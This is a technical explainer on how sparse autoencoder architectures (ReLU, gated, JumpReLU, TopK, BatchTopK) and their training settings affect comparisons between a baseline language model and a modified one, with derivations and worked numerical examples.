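# How sparse autoencoder architecture and training settings affect comparisons between two models

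## What a comparison of two models through sparse autoencoders measures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents that activity at each moment as a sum of a few directions from a fixed set of many thousands. The directions often correspond to recognizable concepts, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. To compare two language models, auditors train one SAE on a baseline model and another on a modified model, look for directions that appear in only one of the SAEs, and attribute those directions to the modification.

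The wider practice is called model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to version control, where a developer reviews only what changed between two versions of a program. It appeals to auditors because they don't have to decide in advance what to look for, whereas a behavioural test only catches behaviour that someone thought to test for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend SAEs on this ground. They concede that simple baselines beat SAEs at detecting or steering a concept named in advance, but argue that those baselines are poorly suited to listing concepts nobody has named. However, with no expected answer to check against, an auditor can easily mistake a by-product of SAE training for a discovery about the model.

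### Activations and the autoencoder

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, a description that comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The activation at a layer is the value of the vector at that point. It has 768 numbers per token in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a model can represent more properties than the vector has numbers, and it spreads each property over many of them.

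In its basic form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write out, an SAE turns an activation $x$ into a longer vector $h$ and then back into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

For each hidden unit, the encoder takes the inner product of $x$ with one row of $W_E$ and adds a bias, and the ReLU function sets negative results to zero. The decoder $W_D$ multiplies each nonzero value $h_j$ by a fixed direction $d_j$, its $j$-th column, and adds up the results. A latent is one hidden unit with its encoder weights and decoder direction, and the dictionary is the full set of decoder directions. A feature is a property that the language model represents, which a latent may or may not capture. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, but much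 of the literature calls both latents and features "features", which makes it easy to mistake a latent missing from the SAE for a feature missing from the model.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second term, the sum of the latent activations times a coefficient $\lambda$, pushes activations towards zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the SAE sparser but less accurate. Other architectures enforce sparsity differently, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest activations (TopK), but all trade accuracy against sparsity.

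Two numbers locate an SAE on that trade. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error divided by the variance of the activations:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always returning the mean. Explained variance is one minus FVU. The SAE's operating point is its L0 and FVU together.

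A good operating point does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve of sparsity against fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" and give the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing. FVU also weights each direction by its variance, so good reconstruction of one dominant direction can hide errors in the others. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction carries about 99.9% of the variance. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. SAEs trained on two models can therefore have the same FVU but differ greatly in how much variance they leave unexplained outside the dominant direction.

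Some latents stop activating on the training data. These dead latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction, but each still has a decoder direction, so a comparison that doesn't exclude them would count them among the latents that one model has and the other lacks. Delisle and Tan exclude them when they compare whole dictionaries.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor chooses a layer in the baseline and a corresponding layer in the modified model. She runs both models on the same text, records the activations, and trains an SAE on each set. For each latent, she then looks for a partner in the other SAE, using a similarity measure and a threshold. Latents with a partner count as shared and the rest as model-specific. The sharing rate is the fraction of latents that have a partner. *Med-SegLens* (2026) uses a compact version of this procedure for medical image segmentation, with one model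 per dataset, one SAE per model at a fixed layer, and a threshold that divides the latents into shared and dataset-specific ones.

Both models need to be given the same text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs from six base models to the chat versions of those models. Switching the text from web documents to chat conversations, with the base model unchanged, raised FVU by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model then added only 2–3%. On these figures, if an auditor gave the base model web documents and the chat model conversations, most of the increase in FVU would come from the change of text.

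Using only one SAE takes less compute. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the base model's published SAE, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model, so no measured difference can come from retraining the SAE. But the SAE's dictionary has directions only for what the base model represented. If fine-tuning creates something new, it will show up as reconstruction error or unusual activity in existing latents, and the auditor will have no new latent to inspect. Training a second SAE on the fine-tuned model can provide new latents, but differences between the two training runs can then affect the comparison.

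### Two ways to match latents

The simplest measure of similarity is decoder cosine. With decoder directions scaled to length one, it is the inner product of the two:

$$s_{\mathrm{dec}}(j,k) = \langle d_j, d'_k \rangle$$

Delisle and Tan count a latent as shared if its cosine similarity with at least one direction in the other dictionary is 0.7 or higher. This method needs no text. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) points out that matching latents by their activations, by contrast, takes considerable data.

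Comparing decoder vectors by cosine similarity assumes that a direction means the same thing in both models, which is generally not true of models trained separately. If the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, the cosine is undefined. Even if the dimensions match, the coordinates need not correspond. In theory the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, and a model could rotate all of them without changing its behaviour. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that the axes are somewhat special in practice and tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimiser, but that gives no reason for the axes of two training runs to line up. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, therefore learn an affine map (a matrix and an offset) from one model's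 residual stream to the other's before transferring features.

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, and its activation space stays roughly the same. Galichin and colleagues compared base and chat activations on identical tokens and found that the cosine similarity was below 0.9 on only 13–17% of them, depending on the layer. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that base-model SAEs, inserted into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, harm next-token prediction only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares SAEs with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned versions of a diffusion language model. The base SAE transfers well at every tested depth but the deepest layer. A low cosine similarity at such a layer may only mean that the activation space has shifted.

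The alternative is to match latents by when they fire. The auditor runs both models over the same tokens, records each latent's activations, and computes the Pearson correlation for every pair:

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(h_j - \mu_j)(h'_k - \mu'_k)\big]}{\sigma_j \, \sigma'_k}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations over the tokens. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, already compared latents by their activations. Nothing in the formula refers to directions, so it works across unrelated models. It does require a common list of tokens, which is why Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted themselves to pairs of models with the same tokenizer. Where tokenizers differ, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, cut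 the token streams into windows that decode to the same text and compare the activations at the last token of each window.

Within one model the two measures usually agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two SAEs on GPT-2 and finds that, above a decoder cosine of 0.5, the coefficient of determination between the measures is 0.87. But Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the measures can disagree even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. (Their activation measure does not subtract the means.) The first case arises naturally when one dictionary splits a general latent into several that fire on separate inputs.

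The number of latents that count as shared between two models depends as much on the similarity threshold as on the similarity measure. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which has a different architecture but the same tokenizer. They trained SAEs of 24,576 latents after every block of both models, ran a million tokens through them, and matched each Pythia latent with the Mamba latent that correlated with it best. The average best correlation was 0.74, and a little over 30% of the Pythia latents exceeded 0.95. They concluded that most features are similar in the two models. An auditor who required a correlation above 0.95 would have labelled well over half of the same Pythia latents specific to Pythia. Those would include most of the latents for complex themes, which are usually the ones auditors look for. The near-perfect pairs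 were mostly simple latents that respond to single tokens, while latents for complex themes tended to score between 0.3 and 0.8 because the two versions responded to the same theme but differed in strength from example to example.

### Four sources of a difference

A confound is something that varies with the factor under study and also affects the result, so its effect can be mistaken for that factor's effect. In an audit, the factor under study is the model, and the obvious confound is the recipe, meaning everything the auditor fixes before SAE training, from architecture and width to learning rate and token budget. Recipes often differ for mundane reasons. When Lan and colleagues compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, the library they used had only one SAE for Llama 3, with 65,536 latents, while the one for Llama 3.1 had 32,768 latents and a different architecture. They were looking for similarity,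 so the mismatch probably worked against their conclusion, but in a search for differences it would produce false ones.

Let $Y$ be any number that an auditor reads off a trained dictionary, such as how many of its latents respond to requests the model refuses. For model $m$, recipe $r$ and random seed $s$, one can write

$$Y_{m,r,s} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_r + \gamma_{m,r} + \varepsilon_{m,r,s}$$

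Here $\mu$ is an overall average, and the model effect $\alpha_m$ is the quantity the auditor wants to measure. The recipe effect $\beta_r$ applies equally to all models, while the model-by-recipe interaction $\gamma_{m,r}$ is the recipe's additional effect on a particular model. Seed noise $\varepsilon_{m,r,s}$ is the variation caused by changing only the random seed. Subtracting the baseline's value from the modified model's cancels $\mu$, so the observed difference is the sum of the differences in the other four terms.

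When both models use the same recipe, $\beta_r$ cancels out of the comparison, but the interaction remains because the recipe can affect each model differently. For example, suppose the modified model's activations are the baseline's multiplied by two. The squared error then grows fourfold but the sparsity penalty only twofold, so the same $\lambda$ penalizes the modified model's latents half as strongly relative to the error, and more of them stay active. The two dictionaries may therefore differ even though the models represent exactly the same things.

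Delisle and Tan's measurements contain a large interaction of this kind. They ranked each SAE's latents by how much the language model's predictions suffer without them, and checked how many of the top 50 have a match in an SAE with another seed on the same model:

| Model | TopK | ReLU with the $\lambda$ penalty | 
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 95% |

With TopK autoencoders on both models, Gemma appears more reproducible than GPT-2 by 84.5 percentage points, but with ReLU autoencoders on both, GPT-2 is ahead by 5 points. The ranking therefore depends on the architecture, even though each comparison holds it constant. These two models are unrelated, and a base model and its fine-tuned version should usually respond more similarly to the same recipe. Still, an auditor who has tried only one recipe can't separate the effect of the model from the interaction between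 model and recipe, because her result is the sum of the two.

Seed noise in SAE training is large enough to affect a comparison of two models. Wang and colleagues repeated their matching with a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model, and the average best correlation was 0.81. It was 0.76 against a Pythia model trained from a different seed and 0.74 against Mamba. Most of the gap between Mamba's score and a perfect match of 1.0 was therefore present when only the SAE training had changed. The drop from 0.76 to 0.74 may be somewhat too small, because Mamba has twice as many layers and each latent therefore had twice as many candidate matches.

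Researchers can respond to these problems in four ways. They can train both SAEs with the same recipe, which removes the recipe effect. They can tune each SAE separately until both reach the same target, such as a given L0 or FVU. They can train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, jointly on both models, which avoids having to match latents afterwards. Or they can train SAEs with several recipes and seeds on each model, and attribute a difference to the models only if it persists across those recipes and seeds.

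## Five ways of making the autoencoder sparse

An SAE has thousands of latents but should use only a few dozen of them on each token, so its architecture includes a rule for which ones stay active. The five common rules are ReLU with an L1 penalty, gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK. They treat strong features almost alike and differ mainly in how they treat weak ones. If one SAE keeps a weak feature and the other drops it, the feature can look to an auditor exactly like one that the modification removed.

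All five use the same linear decoder. They also start from the same kind of encoder output, the pre-activation, to which they then apply their different rules:

$$\pi = W_E x + b_E$$

Some papers subtract the decoder bias from $x$ first, which changes only how one writes the encoder bias.

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The basic SAE uses $h_j = \max(0, \pi_j)$ and a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations, their L1 norm. It can be trained with ordinary backpropagation. On each token, the gradient from the reconstruction error pulls an active latent towards an accurate value, while the gradient from the penalty pulls it towards zero. Inactive latents receive no gradient. The decoder directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to compensate.

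This recipe has no setting for L0. L0 results from training, so an auditor who wants a particular L0 has to try several values of $\lambda$. The SAE computes the same function at inference as in training.

The penalty also has a side effect called shrinkage, the underestimation of activation strengths. Suppose that a token contains a single feature of strength $s$, and that one latent has exactly the right decoder direction, with length one. If the latent takes the value $z \geq 0$, the loss is

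$$\mathcal{L}(z) = (z - s)^2 + \lambda z$$

Its derivative, $2(z - s) + \lambda$, is zero at $z = s - \lambda/2$. Since $z$ can't be negative, the best value is

$$z^* = \max(0,\; s - \lambda/2)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.5. Every active feature shrinks by the same amount, $\lambda/2$, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones, and features weaker than $\lambda/2$ come out as zero.

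Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage in trained SAEs. They asked by what factor one should divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to minimise the squared error. The answer is

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

which equals 1 for an unbiased SAE and falls below 1 when there is shrinkage. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, the ReLU SAEs that kept most of their latents alive had a $\gamma$ of 0.77 at an L0 of 10 and 0.87 at an L0 of 46. The sparser SAE needs a larger $\lambda$ and therefore shrinks more, as the derivation predicts.

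Two experiments suggest that scaling the activations back up after training would not fully correct this. The gated paper took ReLU SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, froze their encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap in reconstruction quality between ReLU and gated SAEs remained. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and searched for the activation values that reconstruct best. The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, and the correction again closed only part of the gap. The L1 penalty therefore seems to affect which directions an SAE learns and which latents it activates, both of which an auditor compares.

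### Gated

A ReLU encoder uses one number both to detect whether a feature is present and to estimate how strong it is. Detection needs a sparsity penalty, but the same penalty biases the estimate of strength.

Detecting a feature and measuring its strength conflict even without a penalty, as a small example in the gated paper illustrates. Feature directions overlap, so a latent's pre-activation is not exactly zero when its feature is absent. Suppose it varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, and around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when the feature is present. A ReLU that cuts off at 0 fires on half of the tokens that lack the feature. Moving the cutoff to 1 reduces this to about 16%, but the ReLU outputs only the amount above the cutoff, so a typical strength of 2 comes out as 1. Doubling the output would restore the average but also double the spread.

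A gated SAE computes two pre-activations, one for each job:

$$h = \mathbb{1}[\pi_{\text{gate}} > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{mag}})$$

The first factor is the gate, which is 1 or 0 for each latent and determines whether it is active. The second determines how strongly it activates. The two paths share their directions to avoid doubling the size of the encoder. Each row of the magnitude weights is the matching row of the gate weights times a learned positive scale, so the paths differ only in their scales and biases.

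The gate is a step function, whose gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The squared error therefore can't teach the gate's bias when to open. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this with a loss of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}})\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}))\|_2^2$$

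The second term applies the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's pre-activation, which does have a gradient. On its own, this term would only push the gate's bias down. The third term, the auxiliary loss, counteracts this by requiring the same positive parts to reconstruct $x$ when passed through the decoder. This loss uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the encoder but not the dictionary. Unfreezing the decoder reduced performance, which supports the researchers' view that the L1 penalty should influence as few parameters as possible.

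As with ReLU, $\lambda$ determines L0 only indirectly. The auxiliary path is not used at inference. The two remaining paths share directions, so together they are equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a threshold on each latent, which sets pre-activations below the threshold to zero and passes those above it through at full size. The gated SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-7B that kept most of their latents alive had a $\gamma$ within 2% of 1.

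### JumpReLU

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train the threshold directly. Their SAE gives each latent a positive threshold $\theta_j$ and penalizes the number of active latents instead of their size:

$$h_j = \pi_j \, H(\pi_j - \theta_j), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_0$$

Here $H$ is the step function that equals 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and $\|h\|_0$ counts the nonzero activations.

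For a single feature of strength $s$, this loss is $s^2$ if the latent is off. If the latent is on, the penalty is $\lambda$ regardless of its activation, so the best activation is exactly $s$, which leaves no error and a total loss of $\lambda$. Turning the latent on therefore gives a lower loss when $s^2 > \lambda$, and its activation is not shrunk. The reconstruction still omits features weaker than $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

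The difficulty is again the gradient. A tiny change in $\theta_j$ usually changes nothing, because no pre-activation in the batch lies exactly at the threshold, so the loss on any one token has zero gradient with respect to $\theta_j$. But averaged over all possible tokens, the loss does change smoothly, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_j} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_j \mid \pi_j = \theta_j] - \lambda\big)\, p_j(\theta_j), \qquad I_j = 2\theta_j\, d_j \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

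Raising the threshold slightly turns the latent off for tokens whose pre-activation was just above it. The first term in the bracket is the resulting increase in squared error, and $\lambda$ is the decrease in the penalty. The density $p_j(\theta_j)$ reflects how many tokens are near the threshold. For an isolated feature, dropping an activation of size $\theta_j$ adds $\theta_j^2$ to the squared error, so the derivative is zero at $\theta_j = \sqrt{\lambda}$, which agrees with the two-candidate argument.

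To estimate this derivative from a batch, the researchers use a straight-through estimator. The forward computation keeps the jump, but the backward computation replaces the missing derivatives with invented ones:

$$\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial \theta_j} \to -\frac{\theta_j}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{\pi_j - \theta_j}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial H(\pi_j - \theta_j)}{\partial \theta_j} \to -\frac{1}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{\pi_j - \theta_j}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

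The function $K$ is a rectangle of width and height one, so a token contributes to the threshold's gradient only if its pre-activation is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold. If the bandwidth $\varepsilon$ is too small, the estimate is noisy because hardly any tokens contribute, and if it is too large, tokens far from the threshold bias the estimate. The researchers chose 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean squared length of one, and found that the shape of $K$ made little difference. All other parameters train on the squared error alone, since the penalty gives them no gradient.

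JumpReLU computes the same function in training and at inference, and $\lambda$ again determines L0 only indirectly. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, had to search for values of $\lambda$ that gave JumpReLU SAEs an L0 of about 16, 32 and 64. The values were 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 for GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 for Gemma 2 2B. Gemma's penalty was five times GPT-2's at the sparsest setting but only 1.25 times at the densest, though its SAEs were also a third wider. An auditor therefore can't convert $\lambda$ from one model to another with a single factor. A variant in *Jumping Ahead* avoids the search by replacing the penalty with $\lambda(\|h\|_0 / L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$. On Gemma 2 9B, it produced SAEs with an L0 close to the target and about the same reconstruction quality.

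### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so $k$ is the L0. It has no sparsity penalty, so the main loss is only the squared error and does not shrink the activations. The same selection rule applies at inference.

Only the $k$ selected latents receive gradients, so a latent that is never selected can't recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. To reduce this, they start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is that error and $\hat{e}$ is its reconstruction from the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, the extra term is $\alpha\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$. According to Bussmann and colleagues, the usual choice is 512 dead latents and an $\alpha$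 of 1/32. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, which had 16 million latents.

TopK also seems to produce fewer stray activations than ReLU. Gao and colleagues described latents with simple token patterns and measured what share of each latent's activations fit its pattern. At a similar L0, this share was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK as for ReLU, with only slightly lower precision. But they considered it a limitation that every token has to use exactly $k$ latents, and suggested constraining the average instead.

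BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, however they are distributed among the tokens. The loss is the squared error plus AuxK, and gradients again flow only through the pre-activations that are kept. In Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens that used very few latents were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

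This rule can't serve at inference as it stands, because a token's activations would depend on which other tokens happened to be in the batch. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, BatchTopK SAEs therefore switch to a JumpReLU with one global threshold. Bussmann and colleagues estimate the threshold as the smallest surviving activation in a batch, averaged over many batches:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{h_{ij}(X) : h_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

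*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise takes its threshold from statistics of the training batches. The threshold is estimated from the selections, not trained by a loss or gradient. All latents share it, whereas a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. Once the threshold is fixed, nothing keeps the average L0 at $k$, so it can drift on text that differs from the training text.

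### The same two tokens under each rule

In this example, one token contains four features with strengths 2, 1, 0.3 and 0.2, and a second token contains a single feature of strength 2. The feature directions are orthogonal, and the SAE has a latent for each. With the settings below, every rule averages two latents per token, counting the slot that TopK can't fill on the second token.

| Rule | First token | Second token | Total squared error |
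|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.75, 0.75, 0.05, 0 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| Gated, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 2, 1, 0.3, 0 | 2 | 0.04 |
| JumpReLU, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 2, 1, 0.3, 0 | 2 | 0.04 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.13 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 2, 1, 0.3, 0 | 2 | 0.04 |

The L1 penalty subtracts 0.25 from every feature's strength, which leaves the third feature at a sixth of its true strength and reduces the fourth to zero. An ideal gate also opens at 0.25, because the auxiliary loss and the penalty together form the same trade-off as in the shrinkage derivation, but the magnitude path then outputs the feature's full strength. JumpReLU's cutoff is $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22.

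TopK has two slots per token, so it drops the first token's weakest of three features and leaves one of the second token's slots unused. In a trained SAE, some latent would usually fire on noise in that slot, because the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive. BatchTopK shares four slots across the two tokens, giving three to the first and one to the second.

Now suppose that an auditor compares two models on these tokens, and that the third feature has a strength of 0.3 in the baseline and 0.2 in the modified model. Everything else is the same. (To avoid a tie, leave out the fourth feature in both.) The value that each rule returns for the third feature is:

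| Rule | Baseline | Modified model | What the auditor concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.05 | 0 | absent from the modified model |
| Gated, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.3 | 0 | absent from the modified model |
| JumpReLU, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.3 | 0 | absent from the modified model |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 0 | 0 | absent from both |
| TopK, $k = 3$ | 0.3 | 0.2 | present in both |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | present in both |

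Under the three rules with a penalty, the feature appears to be gone, although it has lost only a third of its strength. This happens because their cutoffs are absolute and the feature has fallen below them. TopK and BatchTopK select features by rank, and this one is still third on its token and fourth in the batch, so it stays active. At inference, this holds for BatchTopK only if the auditor estimates a separate threshold for each model. If she applied the baseline's threshold of 0.3 to the modified model, the feature would disappear under BatchTopK too.

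Rank-based rules cause a different error. Suppose the third feature stays at 0.3 in both models, but the modified model has a new feature of strength 0.4 on the first token. BatchTopK now keeps 2, 2, 1 and 0.4 and drops the third feature. TopK with $k = 3$ also drops it. The auditor would report one feature gained and one lost, although the modification only added one. With the penalties in the table, both features survive.

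Doubling all of the modified model's activations, as in the earlier example, creates a false difference only under the rules with a penalty. A feature of strength 0.2 rises to 0.4, which is above every absolute cutoff, so it appears to be new. TopK and BatchTopK select the same latents as before.

Real features vary in strength from token to token, so a feature that weakens by a third will usually just activate its latent less often. Weakening affects the dictionary most when a feature rarely passes the cutoff, because an SAE gains little from learning a direction it almost never uses. If a fine-tuned model still shares its base model's activation space, an auditor can check a feature that seems to be missing by measuring the fine-tuned model's activations along the baseline latent's direction. In the example, she would find 0.2 and report a weaker feature instead of a missing one.

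### A common form for the rules

The rules have a common mathematical origin, which Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, set out. Take the dictionary as given and look for the activations $h$ that minimise the squared error plus some penalty $R(h)$. A standard way to solve such problems, the proximal gradient method, alternates between two steps. It first moves $h$ to reduce the squared error, and then applies the penalty's proximal operator, which looks for a nearby point with a lower penalty:

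$$\mathrm{prox}_R(u) = \arg\min_v \; \|v - u\|^2 + R(v)$$

If the method starts from $h = 0$ and stops after one round, it computes $W_D^\top (x - b_D)$ and then applies the proximal operator. An SAE encoder has the same form, with the activation function in place of the proximal operator and a learned matrix $W_E$ that need not equal $W_D^\top$.

Each rule then corresponds to a choice of $R$, along with the condition that activations can't be negative:

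| Penalty or constraint | Activation function | Smallest strength kept | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | ReLU with a lowered bias | $\lambda/2$ | $s - \lambda/2$ |
| L0 penalty | JumpReLU | $\sqrt{\lambda}$ | $s$ |
| At most $k$ active per token | TopK | depends on the token | $s$ |
| At most $nk$ active per batch | BatchTopK | depends on the batch | $s$ |

Zhu and colleagues put a factor of one half before the squared error, so their first two cutoffs are $\lambda$ and $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. A gated SAE combines two rows, using JumpReLU's activation function but training its gate with an L1 penalty.

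The last row comes from *Priors in Time* (2025), which treats the limit on active latents as a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty per active latent that adjusts until the constraint holds. TopK has a separate multiplier for each token, and BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. BatchTopK is therefore an L0 penalty whose $\lambda$ adjusts to reach the required average. In the first version of the example, any $\lambda$ between 0.04 and 0.09 leaves four active latents on the two tokens. When the third feature weakens to 0.2 and the fourth is left out, $\lambda$ has to fall below 0.04 to maintain that average, so the third feature stays active. A JumpReLU SAE with a fixed $\lambda$ makes no such adjustment.

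When the dictionary's directions are orthogonal, as in the example, a single round gives the exact solution. A real SAE has far more directions than dimensions, so the directions overlap and one round gives only an approximation, which the learned encoder is meant to improve. The cutoffs in the table therefore show roughly how the rules behave, but won't exactly match a trained SAE's thresholds. Zhu and colleagues also treat an ordinary ReLU SAE as the case where $\lambda$ approaches zero, and say this is why it reconstructs less well than JumpReLU and TopK. This is less convincing, because the learned bias $b_E$ can supply the missing subtraction. Shrinkage is a more direct explanation.

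AbsTopK, proposed in the same paper, drops the requirement shared by all five rules that activations be non-negative. It keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, so one latent can have a positive activation for "man" and a negative one for "woman". Under any of the five standard rules, this contrast takes two latents, so an auditor who counts latents will count it twice.

### The original reconstruction comparisons

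Each newer architecture appeared in 2024 with evidence that it reconstructed activations better than its predecessors at the same L0, but the papers differed in what else they held constant.

A gated SAE takes up to 1.5 times as much compute to train as a ReLU SAE of the same width, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues matched training compute by giving the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents (196,608 against 131,072 on Gemma-7B). Both kinds used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights. At layer 20 and an L0 of about 28, inserting the ReLU SAE's reconstructions into the model raised its next-token prediction loss by 0.49, compared with 0.25 for the gated SAE's. At many sites, gated SAEs matched the ReLU SAEs' fidelity at half the L0.

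The ReLU SAEs' extra width should have given them an advantage, but much of it went unused. At layer 6, between 5% and 39% of their latents were alive, or at most about 76,000, while most of the gated SAEs had at least 120,000 live latents. The comparison at that layer therefore partly reflects whether resampling had kept the latents alive.

The gated paper also tests the dictionary separately from the encoder, which is closer to what an auditor needs. The researchers replaced the encoders with a stronger search algorithm to find the best sparse combination of decoder directions for each activation. Gated dictionaries kept a small advantage at most levels of sparsity, but the best ReLU dictionary came close to the best gated one. Much of the difference in reconstruction therefore came from how the encoders used their dictionaries.

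Gao and colleagues compared architectures at equal numbers of latents, without adjusting for compute, and used AuxK and the transposed initialisation to keep TopK latents alive. TopK clearly outperformed ReLU on squared error and was about level with gated. It gave the best results when they inserted the reconstructions into GPT-2 Small. They criticised the score that earlier papers, including the gated one, had used for this test. The score compares the damage done by an SAE with that done by replacing the activations with zeros, which is so severe that even poor SAEs score well. Their SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2%, but with its reconstructions inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

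In *Jumping Ahead*, every SAE had 131,072 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens from Gemma 2 9B, but the treatment of dead latents varied. The original gated SAEs used resampling, TopK used AuxK, and JumpReLU had no remedy. JumpReLU matched or exceeded TopK and outperformed gated. About 40% of the original gated SAEs' latents were dead at layer 20, but *Jumping Ahead* also trained gated SAEs with a revised penalty that made resampling unnecessary. These had a trade-off between sparsity and fidelity similar to that of the original gated SAEs, so dead latents probably don't explain why gated did worse than JumpReLU.

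In the same experiments, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs contained more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did, and such latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of each dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. Their effect on a sharing rate over the whole dictionary is negligible, but an auditor who ranks latents by how often they fire would see them first.

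To test BatchTopK, Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on 1 billion tokens from each of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 32, BatchTopK had a lower squared error than TopK on both models and did less damage to their predictions. It also beat JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2. On Gemma, it had a lower squared error than JumpReLU but gave better predictions only at the sparsest setting, an L0 of 16. They also objected that *Jumping Ahead* had compared some SAEs whose L0 differed considerably, a problem that arises with any architecture whose L0 is hard to set in advance.

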